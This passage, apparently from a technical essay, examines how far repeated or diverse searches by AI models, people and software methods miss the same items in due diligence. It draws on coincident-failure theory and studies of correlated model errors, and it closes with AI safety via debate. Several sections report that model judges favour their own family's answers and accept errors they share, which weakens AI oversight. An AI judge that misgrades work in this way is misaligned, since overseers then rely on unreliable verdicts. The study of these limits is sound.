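The order of the runs is arbitrary, so a lucky third run can make the fourth look useless. The buyer can reduce this problem by recording which runs found each liability, then averaging the gain from each added run over several possible orders. The record also provides the counts for estimating how many liabilities no run found, and when someone merges duplicates, it preserves the source of any liability that only one run found.

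Once repeated runs stop producing confirmed finds, changing the search is likely to help more than repeating it. In the due diligence experiment, adding a new way of going through the documents raised recall by 6 to 10 percentage points, while generating more entries in ways the system already used added at most 1.5 points. On two tasks, Karkehabadi and colleagues raised recall from 90% to 93% by combining the pool with the list from one ordinary request to the same model. Adding a different company's model may also help, though how much depends on whether the two models miss the same things.

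When runs stop finding new items, it may only mean that this kind of search has found all it can. In the example with invisible liabilities, runs five to ten add almost nothing, yet all ten runs together still miss ten liabilities. The buyer could easily take the lack of new finds as proof that the list is complete. The next step should be to check the coverage records for documents that no run has read.

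Finding new items at a steady rate is stronger evidence, because it shows that the list was incomplete. Anthropic's 45 cooperating agents kept finding new vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate over a long run. The comparison with independent agents does not show that cooperation was the reason, because the independent agents were told to search only a limited set of locations. Cooperation can save effort by steering agents away from what others have already found, but the searches are then no longer independent, which rules out an ordinary capture–recapture estimate of how many vulnerabilities remain.

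## Why separate searches miss the same items

Two people searching separately can both miss a guarantee because it is on page 94 of an annex. Keeping searchers apart stops them from copying each other, but it doesn't make a hard item easier to find. Software engineers worked out the consequences of this in the 1980s, when they hoped to make critical systems safer by having several teams write the same program independently.

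### Some items are harder to find than others

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that separately written programs will tend to fail on the same inputs. Their argument carries over to searches. Let θ(x) be the probability that a searcher, picked at random from everyone who might do the job, misses item x. Two searchers who work separately both miss that item with probability θ(x)². For an item picked at random, the probability that both miss it is the average of θ(x)² over all items:

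E[θ²] = μ² + Var(θ)

Here μ is the average miss rate, and the variance Var(θ) measures how much θ differs from item to item. If the misses were independent, the chance that both searchers miss an item would be μ². A variance can't be negative, so on average two searchers share at least as many misses as independence predicts, and exactly that many only if every item is equally hard to find.

Suppose a company has 50 liabilities, half in the main text of contracts and half in annexes. A searcher misses each liability in the main text with probability 0.1 and each one in an annex with probability 0.7, so the average miss rate is 0.4. If every liability had that average miss rate, two independent searchers would both miss 0.4² = 16% of them, or eight. With the different rates, they will both miss (0.1² + 0.7²)/2 = 25%, or about 12. The difference of nine percentage points is the variance in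 the miss probability across liabilities, which also makes overlap estimates too low.

The first search mostly misses hard items. On average it misses 20 liabilities, 17 or 18 of them in annexes, so a second search will miss 62.5% of those 20 instead of 40%. A third search will miss 69% of what the first two missed, because the remaining items are harder still.

The searchers in this example have no connection to each other, and once we know which liability is in question, one searcher's result doesn't help us predict the other's. Even two excellent searchers who each miss only 2% of the liabilities will miss the same ones far more often than they would by chance if those liabilities are always in the same kind of annex.

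Eckhardt and Lee also showed that adding programs can make a majority vote less reliable, because the vote tends to be wrong on any input that more than half of programmers would get wrong. In the example, one search misses 70% of the liabilities in annexes. Keeping only those that at least two of three searches found would raise the share missed to 78%, while pooling the findings of all three would lower it to 34%.

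### Searching in a different way

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the argument to teams that deliberately use different methods. If methods A and B have their own miss probabilities, θ_A(x) and θ_B(x), then

P(both miss) = μ_A·μ_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

If one method is strong where the other is weak, the covariance is negative and the two searches together miss fewer items than they would if their misses were independent.

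The table shows four possible second searches for the same company. The first search misses 10% of the liabilities in the main text and 70% of those in annexes, as before.

| Second search | Misses in main text | Misses in annexes | Misses overall | Both searches miss | Independence predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same method again | 10% | 70% | 40% | 25% | 16% |
| Somewhat different strengths | 30% | 50% | 40% | 19% | 16% |
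| Opposite strengths | 70% | 10% | 40% | 7% | 16% |
| Weaker overall, but better in annexes | 80% | 60% | 70% | 25% | 28% |

The search in the last row misses 70% of the liabilities, yet it adds as much as repeating the first search, which misses far fewer. The buyer should therefore care less about a second search's overall recall than about how many of the first search's missed liabilities it finds.

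However, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that a second method can have quite different weaknesses from the first and still be so unreliable that repeating the first would work better. They add that people seldom know the strengths and weaknesses of the available methods in enough detail to choose the best pair.

An experiment on railway signalling software gives some idea of how much changing the method can help. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) used data from computer science students who looked for eight planted faults in each of two simulated programs. In the final data, 27 students read the code and 36 tested the programs by running them. Their task was closer to a search for omissions than writing a program is, because they had to find things.

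Code readers missed 42.6% of the faults on average, and testers missed 48.3%. From the miss rates for each fault, Littlewood and colleagues calculated how often two students would both miss the same one:

| Pair | Both miss | Independence predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Two code readers | 24.4% | 18.1% |
| Two testers | 30.6% | 23.3% |
| One of each | 18.9% | 20.6% |

Testers were the weaker group, but a code reader would still gain more from working with a tester than with another code reader, because some faults were easy for one group and hard for the other. For example, 15% of code readers and 94% of testers missed one fault, while 81% of code readers and 28% of testers missed another. With only 16 faults, the exact figures may not mean much. The mixed pair did better on one program, and slightly worse on the other, than we would expect if the two people missed faults independently.

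The buyer could try something similar by running one search through the contracts and another through the company's bank payments, tracing each payment back to an obligation. The second search would find a forgotten equipment lease but miss a guarantee that has never led to a payment.

### Programs by 27 students and 48 AI agents

The best-known test of whether people working separately make independent mistakes is from 1986. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program without discussing it. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million more and compared their outputs with those of a reference program.

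The programs were very good, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 126 tests, based on the test statistic that Knight and Leveson published. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Similar teaching doesn't seem to explain this, since the shared faults Knight and Leveson analysed all involved students from both universities. One of these faults was an omission. A program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The researchers did not blame the specification, which they had rewritten because others had found it ambiguous in an earlier experiment. Some supporters of the technique criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the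 Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used 23 models from several companies and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 initial tests. Two or more of these programs failed on the same test in 429 of the million main tests, whereas 115 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the programming language often did not change which tests a program failed. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same tests.

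One mistake caused most of the shared failures. The programs had to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The correct method uses the smallest circle that contains the points, but many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger if the points are nearly in a line. Shared training may have contributed to the AI agents' mistakes, but the students' results show that mistakes can coincide without it.

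### Redundancy still helps

Combining programs helped in both experiments. According to the 2001 review by Littlewood and colleagues, a majority vote among three of Knight and Leveson's programs was on average about ten times as reliable as a single program. Some groups of three were still less reliable than some single programs.

Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of the single-program failures. Voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share. The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs made the circle mistake, and groups containing at least two of those 18 accounted for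 nearly all of the remaining failures.

A larger study from July 2026, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* by Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, found a smaller benefit. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 programming-contest problems. The models included GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-v3.2, but none of the largest models of the time. The researchers discarded programs that failed a few basic tests, then compared the rest in pairs. On ordinary inputs, an average of 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. On extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed, the average was 72%.

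These percentages don't show that the programs reasoned alike, because the calculation treats all tests in each group as equally hard. Two programs may fail together more often than predicted just because some tests are hard for everyone, as Eckhardt and Lee argued. The researchers also read roughly 650 faulty programs, which gives better evidence of shared mistakes. For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. Two searches could likewise miss different liabilities for the same reason, so different misses don't prove that the searches have different weaknesses.

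A majority vote raised average reliability from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. With three programs, this was only 43% of the improvement that independence would have allowed. Choosing different models mattered most:

| Groups of three programs | Share of possible improvement achieved |
|---|---|
| All from the same model | 27% |
| From at least two models | 44% |
| All in the same programming language | 37% |
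| In at least two languages | 44% |
| All from the same prompting strategy | 41% |
| From at least two prompting strategies | 44% |

The best pairing of two models had a reliability of 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 of the best single model. This result is for majority votes, not for pooled findings that a judge checks.

A second search is therefore worth running, but multiplying the miss rates would underestimate how many liabilities remain unfound. In the example with 50 liabilities, three searches together miss about nine, while a buyer who assumed the searches were independent would expect them to miss only three.

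### Where the comparison with software ends

Knight and Leveson could count failures because they had a reference program, which earlier researchers had run on several million tests. For each test, they compared 241 results from each student's program with those from the reference. They acknowledged that all the programs, including the reference, might still share a fault that nobody had noticed.

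The buyer has no reference list of liabilities. Two programs given the same input must each produce an answer, and if the answers differ, at least one must be wrong. But two searches that both miss a guarantee leave no disagreement to investigate. The buyer also can't measure θ(x) for an item that nobody has thought of. The software experiments are good evidence that misses will coincide, but the buyer can't use them to work out how often this will happen in a particular data room.

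They also leave out some reasons why searches miss the same items. The students all had the complete specification and access to everything they needed. In a real search, the setup may cause every searcher to miss an entire group of items, such as those behind a paywall. For those items θ(x) is close to 1, so repeating the search hardly helps.

### Causes that a change of method can address

An ambiguous brief can lead separate searchers to the same wrong reading. Two models asked for "the company's liabilities" might both cover only the parent company and omit a guarantee given by a subsidiary. Ron and colleagues found such an ambiguity in the missile specification, which allowed two ways of measuring an angle. The two ways are mathematically equivalent, but they gave different results in borderline cases because the program had to treat nearly equal numbers as equal.

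It helps to have two people write the brief separately, compare their versions before the search begins, and give both searchers the agreed text. Asking one person or one model to phrase the brief in two ways is less useful. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier experiment in which one author wrote specifications in three languages, and they note that these were independent only in syntax.

Two searchers who depend on the same search index will both miss what it lacks, so the second search should find documents another way. In a data room, a model can open every file, including the scanned pages, or follow references from one contract to the next. For a literature review, a searcher can follow citations or go through a journal by hand, as in the *Diabetic Medicine* test.

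Searchers with the same access all miss the sources that their access doesn't cover. A buyer has to ask people outside the data room to learn of side agreements that the seller never uploaded. Lenders, for example, could confirm in writing which guarantees they hold. Similarly, someone reviewing research can ask scientists for unpublished results and check registers for studies that began but were never published.

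Paywalls and foreign languages need other remedies. A model that can read only a paper's abstract may wrongly judge it irrelevant. At least one search should have library access, and each searcher should list the documents it could not open. For sources in another language, a fluent speaker can suggest the terms that local lawyers or researchers use, since searching for a literal translation of "comfort letter" may find nothing.

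Finally, two searchers may both read the right page and decide that it doesn't matter. They might leave out a guarantee because the company has never had to pay anything under it. One remedy is to have the second searcher list every obligation, however minor it looks, and have the judge apply the written test of materiality. This produces a much longer list. Another remedy is to give the second search to someone from a different profession, such as an environmental engineer who knows what it costs to clean up an old paint shop.

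Telling the same model to think like an engineer would be cheaper, but it may not change much. One prompt that Nogueira and colleagues tested asked for unconventional solutions, and the resulting programs still failed much the same tests as the others. Searching contracts differs from writing code, so the buyer could try such a prompt on a few documents with known liabilities before relying on it.

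If a missed liability turns up later, the two coverage records can help explain why both searches missed it. If neither searcher opened the document that contained it, the likely cause is the index or a lack of access. If both opened the document and neither listed the liability, the cause is more likely to be the brief, their idea of what matters, or a clause that neither understood. The buyer can then look for other liabilities that both searches may have missed for the same reason.

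## Blind spots shared by models with related training

Suppose the data room contains a comfort letter, in which the company assures a bank that it will support a struggling subsidiary. Many such letters are not legally binding, but the wording of this one makes it so. Two models from different developers both read the letter and leave it off their lists, because most of what they learned about comfort letters treats them as harmless. A better search tool would not have helped, since both models found the letter.

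Models have a shared blind spot when they miss the same items. Some items are hard for any searcher to find, so even unrelated searchers miss the same ones, and common training may add further shared misses. A buyer paying for a second model needs to know how much of this overlap a different developer's model would remove.

### Where the similarity comes from

Developers train their models on much of the same public web data. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and all three tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen. Spiro suggests that common web data, similar human feedback and similar architecture could explain this, but did not test any of them. The figure of 0.77 probably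 exaggerates the similarity because Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors just because neither knew anything.

Developers often make a new model by training an existing one further. If the existing model never learned that a comfort letter can be binding, the new model will lack that fact too unless the later training covers it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. Two of Meta's Llama models, one apparently built from the other, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. But the figure was 99.9% for a Google model and one from the company Writer, and the researchers knew of no public statement linking those two. A buyer can't always tell from the names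 whether two models are related.

A developer can train one model on another's answers. If the sample reports in those answers never list guarantees, those examples won't train the second model to list them. The two models can come from different companies, and the buyer may never learn that one was trained on the other.

Developers also train their models on people's ratings of their answers. Raters can only penalise what they notice, and someone who reads a fluent report without opening the data room will not notice that it leaves out a guarantee. If raters for several developers work this way, their models could learn to leave out the same things. This is plausible, but none of the studies here tested it.

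A reviewer that shares the writer's notion of a good report may find the report complete because it contains the sections the reviewer would have written. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), models from four open families chose between pairs of answers. Each judge's support for its own family's answers was 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points higher than the other judges' support for those same answers. The judges also found their own family's text easier to predict. Adjusting for this reduced the effect by 61%, though that does not prove familiarity was the cause. The models were older, and none was looking for omissions.

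Shared training also matters when choosing a judge. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It therefore scored less accurate models too highly, especially those from its own developer. Even if a second search finds the comfort letter, a judge with similar training to the first model may dismiss it as immaterial.

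### Three ways to measure it

The simplest measure, *agreement when both err*, is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. Kim and colleagues calculated it for 71 models on 14,042 questions from HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford University. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

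This measure helps detect a common misconception. But it has no direct counterpart for omissions, because two searches that both miss a guarantee give no wrong answers to compare.

*Chance-adjusted similarity* allows fairer comparisons between models of different accuracy. Two very accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, remove that part of the agreement:

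similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. Suppose two models each get 90% of a set of four-option questions right. If they were unrelated, both would be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%. They would pick the same wrong option on a third of that 1%, so chance agreement is about 81.3%. If the models actually agree on 88% of the questions, their similarity is (0.88 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.36. A score of 0 means they agree no more often than unrelated models would. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its final choice.

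This adjustment accounts for the models' accuracy but not for how difficult each question is. It assumes that unrelated models make mistakes on random questions, so a few very hard questions can make two models look similar even if their training has nothing in common.

The *effective number of votes* describes a panel of models that vote. For each question, record a 1 if a model is wrong and a 0 if it is right. The correlation between two models' records, averaged over all pairs, is φ. For a panel of k models,

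effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine models count as nine votes if φ is 0 and as one vote if φ is 1. The formula gives the number of independent errors whose average varies as much as the average of k equally correlated errors.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula in May 2026 to nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation was 0.391, so

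9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18

Adding more models with the same average correlation could never raise the panel above the equivalent of 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes. The majority was right on 72.0% of the items, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Agreement among nine models that a report is complete should therefore reassure a buyer only slightly more than agreement between two.

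### Why effective votes do not predict pooled recall

It is tempting to treat nine searches as 2.18 independent ones and put that number into the formula for pooled recall. This doesn't work, as two invented companies show:

| | Company 1 | Company 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harder liabilities | 20% of the total, which no search can find | 64% of the total, which each search finds 37.5% of the time |
| Easier liabilities | 80% of the total, which each search finds 75% of the time | 36% of the total, which every search finds |
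| Recall of one search | 60% | 60% |
| Average correlation φ | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Effective votes of nine searches | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Pooled recall of nine searches | 80.0% | 99.1% |

Putting 2.25 searches into the formula gives 1 − 0.4^2.25, or 87%, for both companies, which is too high for the first and too low for the second. The correlation φ depends on how often two searches miss the same item, while pooled recall depends on how often all nine do. A buyer who knows only φ therefore can't tell whether the searches found nearly all the liabilities or missed a fifth of them.

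### Does a different developer help?

After adjusting for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that agreement on wrong answers was higher between models from the same developer, by 2.2 percentage points on HELM and 6.6 points on the other leaderboard. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on the leaderboard that recorded architecture. In a smaller test, in which 20 models rated job applicants, the effect of the developer was too small to distinguish from chance.

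Accuracy could matter more. On HELM, when both models in a pair were wrong, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer about 13.5 percentage points more often than two average models did. Goel and colleagues found the same tendency in 130 models, even though they compared each model only with others of similar accuracy from different developers. A common developer therefore can't explain their result, but training on another company's outputs might. The tendency was stronger among models further trained to follow instructions.

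Other studies found little or no effect of family. In Kohli's panel, the correlation was only 0.047 higher for models from the same family. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different developers, and the most similar were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. But the panel had only two same-family pairs, too few to be conclusive. The gap also rose to 0.109 when the models had to choose the better of two answers.

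*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, November 2026) covers more pairs of models. In the study, 15 open models answered 529 Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as how much coffee conference visitors drink. For each question, the researchers measured how far and in which direction each model was wrong on average. These errors had a correlation of 0.833 between models of the same family and 0.825 between models of different families, a difference that chance could easily explain. The correlation was somewhat higher between models of the same generation (0.871) than between models of different generations (0.824). A few questions with extremely large or small answers inflate all these figures, and more robust methods put the overall correlation between models at 0.60 to 0.69. The models were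 fairly small and had reasoning switched off, so the leading models of December 2026 may differ.

The studies conflict less than they seem to. Kim and colleagues studied hundreds of models, enough to detect an effect of a few percentage points that the other two studies could easily have missed. In all three, models from different developers shared most of their errors. A buyer who switches developers to get an independent second opinion should therefore expect only a modest improvement.

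Changing the model may matter more than changing the developer. In the Fermi study, the errors in two answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.906 if the answers came from the same model and 0.591 if they came from different models. Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced its error by a median of only 1.7%. A mixture of five models with similar accuracy did 6.6% better than the average of five teams that each used only one of those models.

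Even so, none of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried was significantly better than a team made up only of the most accurate model. That result is evidence against averaging strong models with weak ones, but it is less relevant to pooling, because a weak model's bad estimate pulls an average in the wrong direction, while a weak search can add a genuine liability to a pool without removing anything. The judge still has to spend time on the weak search's false alarms.

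### Hard items or common training?

Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, tried in October 2026 to separate these two explanations. They used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give one another hints. Each player followed one of two conventions for hints, and models read the opening rounds of 250 games to infer which. Three copies of a model stood in for the three teammates observing each player. The table covers only players about whom the opening rounds provided some evidence:

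| Observers | One observer wrong | All three wrong | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of GPT-5.4-mini | 32.4% | 15.8% | 3.4% |
| Copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.0% | 12.6% | 1.8% |
| Copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.5% | 11.7% | 0.7% |
| Copies of Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 12.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| Copies of Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| Mixture of these four Claude models | 17.4% | 7.5% | 0.5% |

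From GPT-5.4-mini to Opus 5.5, the error rate of a single observer fell by almost two thirds, but the chance that all three observers were wrong fell by less than half. Opus made far fewer of the mistakes that copies of a model make only occasionally, and every copy made most of the mistakes that remained. When one of four Opus answers about a player was wrong, the other three were also wrong 78% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4-mini. Letting Opus reason longer, generating 13 times as much text, made no difference.

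This study also reports an effective number of observers, but calculates it differently, as the logarithm of the chance that all observers are wrong divided by the logarithm of the average error rate. For Opus the result is 1.11, so three copies were worth hardly more than one. This figure suits pooling better than Kohli's because it is based on how often all the observers fail. But calculating it requires the right answers, which a buyer checking for missing liabilities doesn't have.

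To separate the causes, Beaumaster and Schrater fitted a statistical model in which only a player's difficulty and an AI model's accuracy affected the chance of an error. Difficulty explained most of the joint errors. For GPT-5.4-mini and Haiku it explained all of them, but copies of Opus still failed together 1.66 times as often as the statistical model predicted. The mixture of four Claude models showed no such excess. It also had fewer joint failures than copies of Opus, although its members were less accurate on average. Teams that combined three Claude models with GPT-5.4-mini did no better, with all three observers wrong on 7.5% of these players. The extra joint errors therefore seem specific to Opus rather than common to the whole Claude family.

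However, the researchers estimated difficulty from the models' mistakes, so if every model misread a player because of something in the models' shared training, the statistical model would count that player as difficult.

Kohli measured difficulty differently, by how much people disagreed about an item. On the main set of sentence pairs, disagreement explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voting would have achieved. Dividing the items more finely by difficulty raised the share, but at least 66% of the gap remained unexplained on every dataset. We would expect a blind spot from common training to appear as items that are easy for people but hard for models. The two tasks are too different to prove that common training explains the contrast, but the buyer should not assume that a lawyer would struggle to find whatever several models miss.

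### A test with planted errors

Song's October 2026 experiment comes closest to checking a report. Its main purpose was to find out when a different model helps, though its counts have already shown how badly an overlap estimate can go wrong.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, the same model planted five errors in each, one of every type that Song wanted to study. These included a false fact, a contradiction and a piece of missing functionality. Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash then reviewed the texts in 900 sessions, under ten set-ups. The main comparison used new sessions in which the reviewer saw only the text:

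| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

The gain from using GPT-5.4 for one of the reviews is 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.7 to 22.0. This gain could have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than its different training, because it was the strongest reviewer and two reviews by it did almost as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 texts for which no session had failed, the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be chance.

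Results from the weaker outside models add to this doubt. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 20% to 24% of the errors in an average review, depending on whether it also saw the original request, while Claude found 27% in its own work. Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, and adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised that to only 58.0%.

On tutorials, all six set-ups with an outside model reviewing scored higher than all four with Claude, on a measure that combines recall and precision. Claude in a new session scored highest on code. A due diligence report is more like a tutorial than a computer program, which is some reason to prefer an outside model, but Song did not test whether the differences in score were larger than chance.

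In one set-up, Claude reviewed a text, then received a message in the same conversation saying it might have missed something and should start over. This was the only set-up that scored significantly worse than Claude in a new session.

No reviewer was good at noticing omissions. The table shows the share of planted errors that an average review caught:

| Reviewer | False facts | Contradictions | Missing functionality |
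|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, new session | 48% | 37% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35% | 33% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 38% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 53% | 21% |

The outside models also saw the original request here, which should have made missing functionality easier to spot. Even if Claude and GPT-5.4 had never found the same omission, one average review by each would together have caught only 40% of the omissions. Song does not report how many the pair caught, so the 14-point gain for all errors may not apply to omissions.

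The experiment has several other weaknesses:

- Claude's three rounds of reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison uses the best of them. The direction of the result doesn't depend on this choice. Across the rounds, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%.
- A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors partly by looking for Korean keywords, but Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in the first round in English. The program may therefore have missed some of Claude's correct findings and exaggerated the gain from GPT-5.4.
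- Song has no raw output for Claude's reviews and treats those records as unverified.
- Claude thought of every planted error, so the test could not include a kind of error that would never occur to Claude. A real report could.

Song also made the comparison using published results from an older benchmark. A mixed pair of reviewers caught only 0.5 percentage points more of the faulty answers than a same-model pair (confidence interval −1.2 to 2.2). This does not support the main result, but it does not refute it either, because the models dated from early 2024 and only had to say whether an answer contained an error.

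### From wrong answers to omissions

Apart from Song's experiment, these correlation studies measure wrong answers to set questions. Applying their results to omissions is an inference, and shared training could affect a search more or less than it affects those answers.

Two models' omissions could overlap more than their wrong answers do, because a set question already names the topic. A model may correctly say whether a particular comfort letter is binding, yet never mention it when asked to list the company's liabilities. If similar training leads two models to raise the same topics, they could omit the same things even if they answer different questions wrongly.

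But open searches also vary a lot from run to run, as Romanov and Niederer's reference lists did, so a second search has some chance of finding what the first one missed, even if it uses the same model.

Figalová and colleagues' screening experiment resembles a search for missing items more closely than a multiple-choice test does. Pairing GPT-5.4 with Gemini 3 kept more of the eligible records than running GPT-5.4 twice, which suggests that a different developer's model can catch some of the records that two runs of the same model both miss. But the mixed pair also left far more records to read in full, so part of the gain may have come from accepting more records.

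### Choosing who or what searches next

Suppose the buyer can run only one more search. It could use a stronger model from the developer whose model wrote the report, a weaker model from another developer, a lawyer who specialises in loan agreements, or a different method, such as tracing the company's bank payments back to its obligations. No study compares all four, so the buyer has to choose based on what the first search most likely missed.

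A different search method is the best choice if the coverage record shows unopened documents or if the main worry is a side agreement outside the data room, because neither a stronger model nor the lawyer can recognise a liability in a document they have not read.

If the first model opened everything, the more likely problem is that it failed to recognise something. The buyer should probably choose the stronger of the two candidates, even though it is related to the first model, because Song's weaker outside reviewers offered little and the effects of lineage in the other studies were small. This preference is tentative, since the stronger model will repeat some of the first model's misses, perhaps including the comfort letter. If the two candidates are about equally good, the one from another developer is the better choice.

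Once the stronger model has already searched, running it again may add less than running a different, somewhat weaker model, as the Hanabi results suggest. The mixture of Claude models was less accurate on average than Opus, but its members were less often all wrong at once, which is what matters when the buyer needs only one of the searches to find the guarantee.

The lawyer costs much more, but is the best-supported complement to a model. In the screening experiment, the lead researcher and GPT-5.4 together missed fewer eligible records than either pair of models. Kohli's data also suggest that people's errors overlap less than models' do. Ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, while nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5. This comparison is biased towards people, because it counted the answer most people gave as correct.

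Specialists can share blind spots too. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026), a report from a company that sells AI predictions of website tests, describes 15 experts who predicted which of two web pages would do better with customers. They often agreed but did no better than chance, and together they were equivalent to about 1.8 independent experts. Three lawyers from the same practice might all regard a comfort letter as a formality. If the buyer can afford two people, a loan specialist and an environmental engineer are likely to find more omissions than two loan specialists would.

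The advice to hide the first report from the second searcher applies to people too. Beaumaster and Schrater also analysed a large forecasting tournament in which teammates could see one another's forecasts. Two teammates were wrong together about 15% more often than two forecasters from different teams. Forecasters who had only received the same training showed no such increase. The organisers may not have assigned people to teams at random, so this does not prove that seeing the forecasts caused the shared errors. Still, keeping the report from the lawyer for the first few days has almost no downside.

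A buyer who makes many acquisitions can improve on these general results by testing models on its own past deals. Some of those deals will have produced liabilities that came to light only after the purchase. The buyer can run its usual model on the old data rooms, note which of these liabilities the model misses, and see which other candidate model finds the most of those.

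## Rewarding an opponent for naming omissions

Unlike a second searcher, a critic who has read the report can skip the liabilities the buyer already knows about. But the reviewers in the earlier tests had nothing to gain or lose from their answers. Supporters of debate think an opponent who is rewarded for naming omissions will look harder for them and leave the judge with much less to decide.

### One missing item is enough

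The claim that a report omits nothing material covers every item that could exist, but one counterexample refutes it. So the judge only has to check whether the item the critic names is real, material and missing from the report, rather than assess the whole report.

The idea goes back to Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*. They proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, with a human as the judge. They describe a debate of two moves with a formula from logic:

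∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

Here q is the question, x is the first debater's answer, y is the second debater's reply, and H is the judge's verdict on whether the answer stands. The formula means that some answer stands against every reply. In a debate about completeness, x is the report and y is a claimed omission. A report that omits the guarantee fails, because the critic can name the guarantee as y.

The critic picks the strongest reply, and if that fails, the weaker ones would have failed too, so nobody has to go through every possible reply. In Irving and colleagues' example, the question is where to go on holiday, and the first debater says Alaska. The judge can't tell from this answer alone whether a better destination exists, but can compare Alaska with Bali once the second debater suggests it. The first debater may then object that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and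 the second may answer that an express service takes only two weeks. Each move adds another "there exists" or "for all" to the formula. In the due diligence case, the writer might reply that the bank released the guarantee in 2023, and the critic might answer that the release covered only half of the loan.

The method also suits documents too long for a judge to read. One of Irving and colleagues' examples is a 100-page summary of how well quantitative easing works. The debaters would show the judge only small parts of it.

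This doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues' proof that a reviewer who cannot name every candidate cannot certify a list, because in debate the critic still has to think of the candidates. The formula assumes perfect play, in which the critic finds a winning reply whenever one exists. If a real critic never thinks of the guarantee, the incomplete report wins.

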